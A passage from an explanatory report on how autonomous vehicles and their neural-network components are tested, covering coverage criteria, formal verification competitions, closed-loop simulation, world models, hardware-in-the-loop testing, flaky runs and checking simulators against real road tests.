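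Kim and colleagues also found problems in Neural Coverage, a leading criterion from 2023 that measures how widely the outputs of neurons vary. If two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, so more testing can reduce coverage. The criterion's designers addressed this by ignoring any test that doesn't raise the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. Shuffling the same images made it vary by up to 10.42 per cent.

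Researchers now use several alternatives to neuron coverage. Some divide each neuron's output range into sections, and others measure distance from the training data. Another, Input Domain Coverage, is based on the input images instead of the neurons. It compresses the images into a few learned features and checks combinations of those features, much as the shuttle's covering array checks combinations of light and weather. Kim and colleagues report that it correlates strongly with fault detection.

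They also suggest judging a test set by how many deliberately planted faults it exposes. In a small experiment with 101 deliberately faulty networks, an ordinary test set exposed 44 of them. A set of the same kind of images, altered to be closer to the point where the network's answer would change, exposed 46. Coverage of conditions is easier to defend than any measure of neurons when deciding whether the shuttle is ready, because a team knows what to do about a missing combination such as "cyclist, dark, rain".

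### Proving properties of a network

All of these methods test a finite number of inputs, whereas formal verification proves a statement about every input in a region. The statement has the form "for every x in region X, the output f(x) lies in the allowed set Y". For an image classifier, the property proved is often local robustness, which means that the predicted class stays the same if no pixel changes by more than a small amount ε.

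A toy network shows how a proof works. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1. One neuron computes max(0, x₁ − x₂), another computes max(0, x₂ − x₁), and the output is their sum. An engineer wants to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. Each neuron can output at most 1, so adding their separate maximums gives an upper bound of 2, which is too high to prove the property. The verification tool then splits the problem into two cases. If x₁ is at least as large as x₂, the second neuron outputs 0; otherwise, the first neuron does. In both cases the sum is at most 1, so the property holds.

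A network with 300 neurons of this kind could in principle need 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Good tools calculate bounds tight enough that most neurons don't need to be split into cases.

The standard test case is based on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft that looks up its advice in very large tables. Researchers trained 45 small neural networks to approximate these tables. Each network takes five numbers that describe the positions and speeds of two aircraft, and scores five possible advisories, such as "strong left" or "clear of conflict". The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. One property requires that "clear of conflict" never has the lowest score when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

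Researchers have written ten properties of this sort. Four apply to all 45 networks and six apply to one network each, which makes 186 cases to check. Early checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2026 round of VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verification tools, three tools completed all 186 within the limit of 116 seconds per case. They proved that the property holds in 139 cases and found an input that violates it in the other 47.

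The competition's overall winner, α,β-CROWN, comes from a team led by the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. The table shows its results, taken from Ladner and colleagues, on some of the benchmarks closest to autonomous systems and on two others that test its limits.

| Task of the network | Parameters | Questions | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ACAS Xu advisories | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
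| Steering a taxiing aircraft | 203,000 | 60 | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| Recognising indoor objects as the camera moves | 0.5–7.4 million | 100 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Recognising traffic signs | 0.9–1.7 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Classifying photographs (small vision transformers) | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Classifying photographs (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

In the main track, the winner settled 3,164 of 3,373 questions, and Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months, using Anthropic's Claude Code to write the software.

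The table shows that the difficulty depends on more than network size. The tool proved every property of the largest network but left 77 properties of the transformers unresolved, although the transformers are about 2,000 times smaller. The type of network and the size of the input region also matter. Some of the properties of the largest network allow only a single pixel to change.

### What a proof leaves out

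The regions can be tiny compared with the changes a camera sees on a road. In the indoor benchmark, the camera moves by around a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by a few ten-thousandths of a degree. In the transformer benchmark, each pixel can change by one brightness level out of 255. Accidental changes, such as rain or a new viewing angle, and deliberate attacks, such as a sticker on a sign, alter some pixels far more than that.

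It is harder to prove properties over wider regions, and training a network to resist larger changes reduces its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe a network trained to withstand changes of up to eight brightness levels. It classified only 57 per cent of ordinary test photographs correctly, and α,β-CROWN could certify 35 per cent as both correctly classified and robust. For changes of up to two levels, a network of the same design classified 84 per cent correctly, and α,β-CROWN could certify 66 per cent.

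One way to cover a wider range of scenes is to put an image generator in front of the network, as the taxiing benchmark does. The generator takes the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that vary the surroundings, and produces a camera image for the controller. A proof then covers a range of positions, but only for the generator's images of a taxiway, and a real camera may record something the generator would never produce.

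Local robustness also doesn't test whether the network's original answer was correct. If a network mistakes a child for a post, a tool may be able to prove that it will keep making that mistake under every small change in brightness. The ACAS Xu properties are better in this respect because they specify what the advice should be, but ten properties don't define good advice in every encounter. They also assume that the five input numbers are correct, and they don't cover how pilots respond.

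Verification tools can also give wrong answers. Most verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, so an answer very close to a limit can depend on the machine. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one wrong verdict or failed to support a refutation with a valid counterexample, and the winner did so once. On the transformer benchmark, the tool ACT reported that all 200 properties hold. The benchmark's designers had already removed most cases with known counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may fail to expose unsound tools, so ACT's result needs a second check before anyone relies on it.

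Such a proof is still much stronger evidence than any number of sampled tests when the network is small and has a few meaningful inputs. For a camera network, it is currently more like a very thorough perturbation test around particular images.

### Component errors and system failures

Even a perfect measurement of a component's errors wouldn't show how often the vehicle fails. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl et al., 2026), a review of 235 studies, cites three experimental papers that compared offline tests, in which a network processes recorded data, with online tests, in which its outputs drive the vehicle. An input that causes a failure in one kind of test may not cause one in the other.

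Part of the reason is that the offline score doesn't show how errors are spread over time. Suppose the shuttle's network processes ten frames a second and scores 95 per cent offline, missing 5 per cent of cyclists in recorded frames. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing a cyclist for a full second is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion, and software that tracks objects between frames can fill the short gaps. But if the network misses the same 5 per cent of cyclists in every frame, perhaps because they wear dark clothes, the shuttle will miss one cyclist in twenty entirely.

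Steering errors can accumulate in a similar way. Two networks might each set the shuttle's heading wrong by one degree in every frame. The first errs alternately to the left and right, so the shuttle wobbles slightly. The second always errs to the left, so at 30 km/h the shuttle drifts about 15 centimetres sideways each second and is a metre out of place after seven seconds. Their mean squared errors on recorded frames are identical, so a score like the 99.9 per cent of the DeepXplore steering networks would be the same for both.

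A recording also doesn't change in response to the network's steering. The human driver stayed near the middle of the lane during recording, so every frame shows the road from there. Once the second network controls the shuttle, its drift produces views from the edge of the lane. Its training may have included no such views, and its errors there may be larger, which would push the shuttle further out.

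A network can also make many errors offline that don't affect how the vehicle drives. If it labels a bus as a lorry, every frame counts as an error, but the shuttle still stops behind the bus. Missing a parked car on the far side of a square usually has no effect either. Teams can make offline scores more useful by giving more weight to errors about objects in the vehicle's path and within stopping distance, but to choose those weights they need to know how the rest of the system uses the network's output.

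Formal verification has the same division. Most VNN-COMP problems concern a network's output for a given input. Sasaki and colleagues (2026) report on a separate competition within ARCH-COMP, in which tools must prove properties of a network and the machine it controls as the two interact over time. These properties are closer to what a safety engineer wants to know, but proving them requires a mathematical model of the machine.

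One VNN-COMP benchmark tests whether a learned controller keeps a small drone stable. The verifier α,β-CROWN settled all 80 cases, proving 68 and refuting 12. To make this possible, the designers replaced the drone's flight equations with a second small network trained to imitate them. The proofs apply to that network, which models flight in only two dimensions, so someone still has to show that the real drone flies the same way.

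### Current guidance

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) is a companion to its guidebook on autonomous systems. It advises government test teams that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Its reasons are mostly those Tate gave for autonomous systems, such as opaque reasoning and sensitivity to small changes in input. The guidebook does not give special treatment to AI that follows hand-written rules, because it is "just software" to a tester.

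The department also wants testers to use formal methods alongside physical tests. The competition results suggest this is practical for a small controller with a few inputs, but much less practical for a network that has to interpret camera images in the rain. Like the 2024 manual, the guidebook leaves generative AI and a fuller treatment of reinforcement learning for later.

Machine learning poses a particular difficulty for civil aviation, because existing aviation software standards call for engineers to trace each requirement to lines of code. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published a second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, with guidance for Level 1 applications, which support a person's own abilities, and Level 2 applications, in which a person and the software work as a team. The guidance does not cover more autonomous systems. EASA's approach centres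 on "learning assurance", meaning evidence that the data and the training process were sound and that the network will work on new inputs. MLEAP, a two-year research project managed by EASA, looked for concrete ways for a manufacturer to provide that evidence.

The joint standard that should give manufacturers a common process is late. SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE, which develops standards for European aviation, formed a committee in 2019 to write it. It will be called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 at SAE. The committee released a draft for comment in August 2025, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). The target publication date was June 2026, according to slides from the same month, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). In June 2026, EUROCAE (2026) still listed ED-324 as under development.

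The committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists the standard as a draft with a new target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting information, worked use cases and an analysis of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning are due in June 2027. Until the standard appears, a manufacturer that wants to put a learned component in an aircraft has to agree with the regulator, case by case, on what evidence is enough.

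## How a simulated test is built and run

Engineers test whether the shuttle stops in time by connecting its driving software to a simulated street and letting it drive. In a closed-loop simulation like this, unlike in a test on recorded images, the software's actions change what it senses next.

### One run from start to finish

Suppose the testers run the scenario with the child and the parked van. The shuttle travels at 30 km/h, and the child steps into its lane 12 metres ahead and freezes there. The simulator first loads the scenario by building the street, placing the van, child and shuttle, and setting the light and weather.

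The simulator then repeats a short cycle. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin describe this cycle in *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems* for CARLA, an open-source driving simulator that normally advances in steps of 0.05 seconds. At each step, sensor models calculate what the vehicle's cameras and lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses) would record from its current position. The driving software uses this data to command the steering, throttle and brakes. A vehicle model calculates how the vehicle moves during the step, the other actors move too, and the next step starts from the new positions.

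Drone simulators use the same cycle. In *AirSim* (2017), the flight controller receives simulated sensor data and returns signals for the motors. A vehicle model converts these signals into forces and torques, and a physics engine uses them to calculate the drone's next position.

The run ends when the vehicle reaches its destination or runs out of time. A program then applies a pass-fail rule to the log. One common rule uses time to collision (TTC), the number of seconds until the vehicle would hit the object ahead if both kept their current speeds:

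TTC(t) = d(t) / (v(t) − u(t))

Here d(t) is the gap at time t, v(t) is the vehicle's speed, and u(t) is the object's speed in the same direction. The formula applies only while the gap is closing. Otherwise, TTC counts as infinite. The shuttle's testers might set this rule for the whole run:

minimum of TTC(t) ≥ 1 second

When the child appears, TTC is 12 ÷ 8.33, or 1.44 seconds. Suppose the software takes 0.3 seconds to detect the child and apply the brakes, which then slow the shuttle by 6 metres per second every second. TTC falls to a minimum of 1.11 seconds, then rises as the shuttle slows. The shuttle stops 3.7 metres from the child and passes the test. If the software takes 0.5 seconds instead, the shuttle still stops two metres from the child, but it fails the test because TTC falls to 0.83 seconds. The verdict depends on the threshold someone chose, but a rule like this catches near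 misses that a check for collisions would not.

TTC also misses some dangers. If the shuttle follows one metre behind a bus at the same speed, its TTC is infinite. Testers therefore combine several rules. The CARLA benchmark that Osikowicz and colleagues used has eleven, including rules on collisions, red lights, stop signs and lane keeping. Some penalise a vehicle for blocking others or driving much more slowly than surrounding traffic, so it can't pass the test by standing still.

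### Recorded traffic and reactive traffic

The simplest way to get realistic traffic is log replay, in which every other road user follows the path it took in a recorded drive, at the same times. This requires no model of human behaviour, and the traffic is believable as long as the system under test drives much as the recording vehicle did.

Replay can mislead when the system behaves differently than it did in the recording, because recorded actors can't react. Suppose a car followed the shuttle over wet leaves during the recording, and the new software brakes for the leaves. The recorded driver had no reason to brake, so the replayed car hits the back of the shuttle, a crash that a real driver might well have avoided. Replay can also make dangerous driving look safe. If an oncoming driver gave way at a narrow gap in the recording, the replayed car gives way at the same moment however aggressively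 the new software drives.

Some developers reduce this problem by keeping the simulation close to the recording. In *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026), other road users follow their recorded paths, but each simulation starts only 1.2 seconds before the event of interest, so the vehicle has little time to drift from the recorded situation. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes tests that count a collision only if the vehicle is within 4 metres of its recorded path. That rule removes many false alarms, but it discards the runs in which the software did something very different from the human driver.

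Rear collisions are particularly hard to interpret. In one set of NVIDIA's tests, covering 574 recorded scenes, a driving model called Alpamayo 1.5 had a collision rate of 6.9 per cent, of which rear collisions made up 5.3 percentage points. This could happen because the cars behind can't brake or because the driving model brakes too often.

Reactive actor models compute each road user's next movement during the run. In a simple car-following model, the car accelerates towards a target speed and brakes when the gap to the car ahead gets too short. CARLA's built-in TrafficManager module controls all the cars, cyclists and pedestrians at every step. Other models draw each action at random, with probabilities fitted to observations of real drivers, or learn from recorded drives how people tend to move.

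With reactive traffic, the car behind the shuttle brakes too. But if every simulated driver is attentive and polite, the shuttle can repeatedly brake for leaves without causing a crash, and the testers never learn that its braking annoys and endangers people. Replay is therefore good for checking that new software still handles a known event, while reactive traffic is better for testing decisions that other people would respond to, such as merging.

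### Producing the sensor data

Artists model the buildings and trees on CARLA's streets by hand, and programmers write sensor models that calculate what a camera or lidar would detect there. A lidar model, for example, traces each laser beam to the first surface it hits and may drop some of the weakest returns, as a real sensor does. Engineers can place any object anywhere in the scene, view it from any angle and know its exact position. But building a convincing town takes a lot of work, and a network trained on real images may behave differently on artificial ones.

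**Neural reconstruction** starts from a real drive instead. Software takes the recorded camera images, often with lidar data, and fits a three-dimensional model to them. One method, the neural radiance field, trains a network to give the colour and density at each point in space. Another, 3D Gaussian splatting, represents the scene as a large number of soft, coloured blobs. An algorithm adjusts the position, shape, colour and opacity of the blobs until images of the model match the recording. To calculate the colour C of a pixel, the renderer combines the blobs along its line of sight from front to back:

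C = Σᵢ cᵢ αᵢ Πⱼ₍ⱼ<ᵢ₎ (1 − αⱼ)

Here cᵢ is the colour of blob i, αᵢ is its opacity at that pixel, and the product is the share of light that the blobs in front let through. If a grey blob with opacity 0.6 lies in front of a solid white wall, the pixel is 60 per cent grey and 40 per cent white.

Once the model fits, engineers can move the camera and see the street from a slightly different position. This works well near the original route. Further away, the view includes sides of objects that the cameras never recorded, and the images show blur, ghosting and floating fragments. Pedestrians are also difficult to model, because their limbs move while the cameras pass. The model covers only the recorded place and conditions, so an engineer can't easily turn a dry street into a snowy one.

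**World models** are networks that learn from large amounts of video to generate what the sensors would record next. NVIDIA trained OmniDreams on about 21,500 hours of driving in 15 countries. The model receives a starting image, a text description of the conditions, its own recent frames, and a simple map that shows road users as boxes and lanes as lines. The simulator updates this map after each driving decision, and OmniDreams turns it into realistic video.

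If the boxes follow a recording, the pedestrians that the world model draws around them do too, so they can look realistic without reacting to the vehicle being tested. NVIDIA also trained a version that can animate an unusual object, such as an animal, without a box. The simulator then has no position for the animal, so testers have to use the generated images to estimate the gap before they can calculate a time to collision.

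OmniDreams generates more realistic-looking video than reconstruction when the vehicle leaves its recorded path. NVIDIA compared it with its own reconstruction system, NuRec, using a score for how much generated video differs statistically from real video. The two systems scored similarly near the original route, but NuRec got much worse with distance while OmniDreams stayed fairly stable. The score measures appearance, and video can look right while showing a traffic light in the wrong colour. It also doesn't show whether tests in the simulator would give the same results as tests on a real road.

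World models can accumulate errors during a run because each new frame builds on earlier generated frames. On the same kind of score, where lower is better, OmniDreams went from 95.5 in the first five seconds of a run to 268.4 between seconds 15 and 20. OmniDreams also generates video in blocks, so in the comparison with NuRec the driving models could change their plans only every 0.533 seconds, during which a shuttle at 30 km/h travels 4.4 metres. In the test with the child, an extra delay of 0.2 seconds turned a pass into a fail.

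Developers have put world models to several uses:

- Waymo (2026), which runs driverless taxis, generates matching camera and lidar data for events its cars have never recorded, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road. Its engineers also rerun real drives with a different decision, to see whether a car that yielded could safely have gone first. They can change the road layout, the traffic or the weather, and convert ordinary dashcam videos into simulations.
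- Wayve, a British developer, described *GAIA-2* (2025) as a source of varied multi-camera scenes, including dangerous situations caused by its own vehicle or by others. Its successor, GAIA-3, is for evaluating and validating Wayve's driving AI, as James (2025) reports.
- Xiaomi connects its model to the software that drives its cars. According to *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026), that software then drives through long generated scenes in closed-loop tests.
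- *HelloWorld* (2026) pairs a world model with Alpamayo 1.5 and generates new views along whatever path the driving model chooses.
- NVIDIA uses OmniDreams to compare driving models, and a retrained version to clean up faulty images from reconstructed scenes. A person can also take the driving model's place in the loop, which NVIDIA recommends for debugging and for collecting demonstrations by expert drivers.

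The retrained version combines the two methods. It takes the layout of a real street from the reconstruction and uses the world model to fill in what the cameras missed. This seems a sensible compromise for most tests, because purely generated scenes are most useful for events nobody has recorded, and those scenes have nothing to be compared with.

### Adding real hardware

A simulated run can contain real parts. Engineers name the main arrangements after the part of the system that they put "in the loop".

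| Type of test | What is real | Speed | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-in-the-loop | Nothing; even the driving logic is a simplified model | Often much faster than real time | Building the models |
| Software-in-the-loop | The driving software | Faster or slower than real time, with many copies at once | Computing, especially for realistic images |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | The software and some of the vehicle's hardware, such as its computer | Real time | A test bench for each simultaneous run |
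| Vehicle-in-the-loop | The whole vehicle, in partly or fully simulated surroundings | Real time, plus time to reset | A vehicle, a site and a crew |

A model-in-the-loop test can show early that a braking rule is too weak. A software-in-the-loop test can find coding errors, but the software may run on a much faster computer than the one in the shuttle. Hardware-in-the-loop tests show whether the shuttle's own computer overheats, drops messages or takes 0.5 seconds instead of 0.3. These tests have to run in real time because the hardware runs at its own speed. Vehicle-in-the-loop tests add the real brakes, tyres and suspension.

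The time needed to run all 1,048,576 combinations of the shuttle's ten factors, at 20 seconds each, depends heavily on the test method. At the speed NVIDIA reports for four-camera images on a single GPU (the type of chip that does most AI computing), a thousand GPUs would generate the images in about 14 hours. One hardware bench would take 243 days, and one shuttle on a closed site, at five minutes a run including the reset, would take ten years of continuous testing.

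Producing realistic images in software still takes a lot of computing, though. OmniDreams can generate video for one camera faster than real time on one GPU, but it needs several GPUs to do so for four cameras. NVIDIA acknowledges that reconstruction takes much less computing.

Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that the names in the table don't specify exactly which parts of a test are real. They suggest reporting this separately for the scenario, the actors, perception, localisation (how the vehicle works out its position), actuation, and the computer and software. Two tests that are both called vehicle-in-the-loop can differ in most of these.

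*The ultimate driving test for AI* (Urtasun, 2025) describes a vehicle-in-the-loop test run by Waabi, a company that develops self-driving trucks. A real truck drives on an empty track while its onboard computer adds simulated road users to the camera and lidar data within a few milliseconds. The truck physically brakes for a simulated pedestrian, which tests the brakes and the timing without endangering anyone. The next scenario can start immediately, whereas staging one with dummies and stunt drivers takes careful preparation. By July 2025, Waabi had used the method for more than two years. Because the pedestrian's appearance is synthetic, the test provides little evidence about whether the truck would detect a real one.

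The practitioners Song and colleagues interviewed choose between these tests according to the evidence they need. Two interviewees emphasised moving tests into simulation where possible, because physical tests are slow, costly and sometimes dangerous. Before a physical test, engineers may have to fit the vehicle with extra cameras, positioning equipment and devices that read its internal signals. Teams don't always work through the types of test in order, and they may return to software tests when the software changes.

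### Live, virtual and constructive exercises

Military systems rarely work alone, and a realistic test of an autonomous aircraft may need dozens of other systems. The armed forces therefore combine live, virtual and constructive elements in one exercise. Live elements are real machines in a real place. Virtual elements are simulated machines with real people at the controls, and constructive elements are simulated machines with simulated people.

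For example, an autonomous drone might fly over a test range while a pilot in a ground simulator flies a virtual aircraft beside it. A computer simulates twenty enemy aircraft and sends their positions to the drone as if its own radar had detected them. The drone has to manoeuvre in real air, and its teammate is a real person who can hesitate or misunderstand. Because the enemy aircraft are simulated, they can shoot at both without hurting anybody.

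Testers can run a purely constructive exercise faster than real time and repeat it thousands of times overnight. Once a real aircraft or pilot joins, everything has to run in real time. A live aircraft also adds the costs of fuel, crews and range time. The Department of Defense guidebook also lists the costs of the simulation tools and the specialist work of connecting them. It recommends common interfaces so that testers can swap one element for another. It predicts overall savings, mainly because programmes need fewer prototypes and live tests, but gives no figures.

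The guidebook advises starting with mostly constructive elements and adding virtual and live ones as the system matures. For live tests, engineers can put the autonomy software first in a cheap small drone, then in the X-62A VISTA, a modified fighter for flight research, and only then in the operational aircraft. An early crash costs far less than a later one. But a small drone doesn't handle like a fighter, so the team has to repeat tests that depend on how the aircraft flies.

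### Why repeated runs can differ

Running the same scenario twice with the same software can give different results. Osikowicz and colleagues repeated 220 short CARLA routes, each with one dangerous event, and found that 43.6 per cent were flaky, meaning they passed on some runs and failed on others. Collisions with other vehicles were among the results most affected. In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, only 3 of 1,000 scenarios were flaky. The team used different driving software in each simulator, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the simulator. In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023), Amini, Naseri and Nejati also found that flaky tests were common across five test setups.

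Some variation is deliberate, because real sensors and drivers vary. A simulator may drop lidar points at random or let simulated drivers make random choices. Testers can reproduce such a run by fixing the seed, the number from which a program generates its random sequence. World models that generate video from random noise also need a fixed seed to reproduce a run.

Unintended variation is harder to remove. CARLA uses a game engine, which splits its calculations among several processors to draw images quickly. The processors don't always finish in the same order, and order matters because computers round their results. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A difference that small can delay a detection score from crossing its threshold until the next step. The shuttle then brakes 0.05 seconds later and 42 centimetres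 further on, a car behind it reacts differently, and the two runs diverge. Osikowicz and colleagues found that runs in CARLA varied considerably within the first ten seconds.

*On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) found significant variation between identical CARLA runs and recommends that testers work out the conditions under which this variation stays tolerable. The system under test can also cause variation. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) includes a lift controller that assigns lifts using a randomised search, so its results vary even in a perfectly repeatable simulator.

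Flaky tests waste engineers' time, because a failure may vanish when they try to investigate it. They can also hide faults. If a scenario fails on one run in ten, a single run has a 90 per cent chance of missing the problem, and testers need 22 runs for a 90 per cent chance of seeing it. A lucky run can also make a new software version appear to have fixed a fault. Fixing every seed makes debugging easier, but testers should then repeat the test with different seeds, because rerunning it with the same seeds repeats the same random choices.

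*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) proposes running each test in two simulators and giving more weight to results on which they agree. This takes roughly twice as much simulation. It should filter out failures caused by errors in only one simulator, but it can't catch errors that both share, such as making braking on wet leaves too effective.

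## How a simulator's results are checked against reality

If two simulators both overestimate how well a car brakes on wet leaves, a team can discover the error only by testing a car on real wet leaves. Engineers call the difference between a simulation and the matching real situation the reality gap. It can arise in any part of a test, such as the camera images, the tyres, the pedestrians' movements or the computer's reaction time. No simulator removes it completely, so testers have to find out which differences would change their conclusions.

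### False confidence and false alarms

Lambertenghi and colleagues describe two ways the gap between simulation and reality can mislead testers. If the simulator is less demanding than reality, a system can pass in simulation and fail on the road, which gives testers false confidence. The opposite error is a false alarm, a simulated failure that doesn't happen in reality.

Suppose the simulator models wet leaves as having the same grip as damp asphalt. The shuttle stops short of the child in every simulated run, but slides too far on real wet leaves. Or suppose the lidar model turns raindrops into solid points that the real lidar would filter out. The simulated shuttle then brakes in every shower, and its engineers work for a week on a defect the real shuttle doesn't have.

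False confidence is usually more dangerous than false alarms, because people investigate failed tests but seldom investigate passed ones. But after investigating several false alarms, engineers may dismiss the next failure even if it is real. They may also adjust the driving software to suit the simulator and make the software perform worse on the road.

Testers can reduce false confidence, but get more false alarms, by setting a stricter criterion in simulation than on the road, such as a minimum time to collision of 1.3 seconds instead of 1. Lambertenghi and colleagues think this may be appropriate where false confidence has worse consequences, as long as testers also report the extra false alarms.

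### Credibility for one stated use

A simulation is credible to the degree that somebody has shown it to be fit for a stated use. A simulator with accurate brakes but unrealistic pedestrians may be fit for checking whether the shuttle stops in time once it has detected a child, but not for checking whether the camera network detects the child. Calling the whole simulator "validated" would therefore be misleading.

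The same applies to parts of a simulator. TechWorks' *Guidelines for the creation of a sensor model simulation handbook* (2026) asks developers to show that a sensor model is credible within the particular simulator that uses it. A good lidar model can still give bad results if the simulated street has the wrong surfaces.

Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme, has a virtual-testing protocol that checks models against physical tests. The protocol allows idealised perception, so the simulated car can receive the correct positions of the objects around it. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that a good result therefore doesn't show that the car's perception is robust.

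How accurate a simulator must be also depends on the decision it supports. A fairly crude simulator can help a team find faults, because the team can check each failure on a test track. To compare two software versions, the team needs the simulator's errors to affect both about equally. A pass-fail decision requires correct verdicts near the threshold, and an estimate of how often the shuttle will fail in service also requires a realistic mix of scenarios.

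### Running matched tests

The check starts with a written claim. For the shuttle, it might be that on dry or wet asphalt, at 10 to 30 km/h in daylight, simulator and closed-road tests agree on whether the shuttle keeps a TTC of at least one second from a pedestrian. The team should also decide beforehand how much disagreement it will accept, because otherwise almost any result can look close enough.

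The crew then runs a set of scenarios on the closed road, with a dummy in place of the child, and repeats them in the simulator. Real tests never go exactly to plan, so the crew measures what happened on the road and puts those values into the matching simulation. For example, a shuttle that arrives at 28.7 km/h instead of 30 needs about half a metre less to brake at 6 metres per second squared, and the crew could otherwise mistake that difference for a simulator error. They also hold back some real runs when tuning the simulator so that they can check it against data it wasn't tuned on, as machine-learning engineers do with test images.

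Testers can compare the real and simulated runs at several levels, starting with the sensor signals. They might count the lidar points on the dummy in each run, or run the detection network on real and simulated images of the same scene. The second check is important because images that look alike to a person can produce different responses inside a network.

Next, testers compare the **system's behaviour**, such as when the shuttle brakes and how it steers. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Daza and colleagues ran the same planning and control software in CARLA and on a real road. They compared steering angles, sideways errors, sideways acceleration and jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes), partly by calculating correlations. A correlation shows whether two signals rise and fall together, but not whether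 they are the same size. It would be 1 even if the simulated shuttle always strayed exactly half as far from its path as the real one, so testers also need the differences in metres and seconds.

Finally, testers compare the **verdicts**. A difference in the sensor signals matters to a pass-fail test only if it changes the shuttle's behaviour enough to change the result. Repainting the parked van, for example, might change thousands of pixels without affecting the verdict. Testers can find out which differences matter by altering one part of the simulation at a time. In the earlier scenario with the child 12 metres ahead, the shuttle passed with a braking delay of 0.3 seconds. It fails if the delay grows to about 0.39 seconds, or if the brakes are about 18 per cent weaker.

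In this scenario, a simulator that omits a tenth of a second of camera delay is worse than one that renders vans poorly. If the child were 25 metres ahead, omitting the delay would not change the test result.

### When the real test is partly simulated

The road tests need checking too, because some of their conditions are artificial. Testers can't control when it rains, so they often spray water from nozzles over a closed test field. This exposes real cameras and lidar to water drops, but the drops may not resemble natural rain.

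Facilities usually describe this rain by its nominal intensity, the figure they set on the equipment. Xia and colleagues cite measurements by the ROADVIEW project at two facilities. At CARISSMA, a setting of 50 millimetres an hour produced about 31. At PAVIN, a setting of 175 produced about 139, and a setting of 17 produced about 19. A team that validates its rain model against the nominal figures would build these errors into the simulator.

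Artificial rain must match real rain in the size, speed and number of its drops as well as its intensity, because all of these affect a sensor. In a study reviewed by Xia and colleagues, Montalban and colleagues tested lidar in artificial rain of 20 to 120 millimetres an hour. The number of lidar points on the target fell at medium to high intensities but partly recovered at 120. The researchers attributed the recovery to a change of nozzles, which altered the drops and the spray pattern. Without that explanation, a tester might conclude that the lidar works better when rain becomes very heavy.

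Xia and colleagues propose rating each path a test might take through a facility's artificial rain, instead of giving the whole facility one figure. They measured drop sizes and speeds at 45 points in a 2.4 by 7.2 metre area and compared them with about 10,000 samples of real rain. They also compared lidar's response with 728 samples recorded in real rain. Each path received an equivalent real rainfall, an uncertainty band and a realism score.

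Rain on the two preferred paths was equivalent to 11.54 ± 0.31 and 8.28 ± 0.34 millimetres an hour, so one had 39 per cent more rain than the other within an area of about 17 square metres. Their realism scores were 0.43 and 0.46. The method is useful for choosing where to put the sensor and for reporting the rain it was exposed to. But a ranking of paths can't show that the best one is realistic enough for a particular test. To judge that, testers would have to know how much error in the rain would change the test's verdict.

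### How high agreement can hide missed failures

Suppose the shuttle's team runs 200 matched scenarios and gets these verdicts.

| | Passed on the closed road | Failed on the closed road | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Passed in simulation | 184 | 8 | 192 |
| Failed in simulation | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Total | 190 | 10 | 200 |

The simulator misses eight of the ten failures that occur on the road, and six of the eight failures it predicts are false alarms. Its results still match the road results in 186 of 200 scenarios, or 93 per cent. A program that printed "pass" for every scenario would match them in 95 per cent.

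A simulator can easily reach high agreement with real tests when nearly every scenario is a pass. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore want researchers to publish the full table of verdicts, with routine scenarios separate from those near the pass-fail limit. Missed failures and false alarms also need separate rates. Here the simulator misses 80 per cent of real failures and gives a false alarm in about 3 per cent of real passes.

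Ten real failures are too few to measure the first rate well. With eight misses out of ten, the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 44 to 97 per cent. The team can collect more failures by choosing harder scenarios, such as those with a shorter distance to the child, but the results then apply only to that harder mix of scenarios.

A single mismatch may also come from run-to-run variation, so the team should repeat each scenario before blaming the simulator.

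### Uncertainty and limits of use

Repeating a simulation makes its average result more precise but doesn't correct errors in the model. If the simulated shuttle's brakes are more effective than the real ones, the average of ten thousand runs will still reflect that error. Testers need the matched runs to learn how far the average is from reality.

Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest conformal prediction, which uses past errors to set a margin of error for new results. For each of the 200 matched scenarios, the shuttle's team subtracts the real minimum TTC from the simulated one, then sorts the differences from smallest to largest. Suppose the 191st is 0.25 seconds. If a new scenario comes from the same mix as the first 200, there is at least a 95 per cent chance that the simulator overestimates its minimum TTC by no more than 0.25 seconds.

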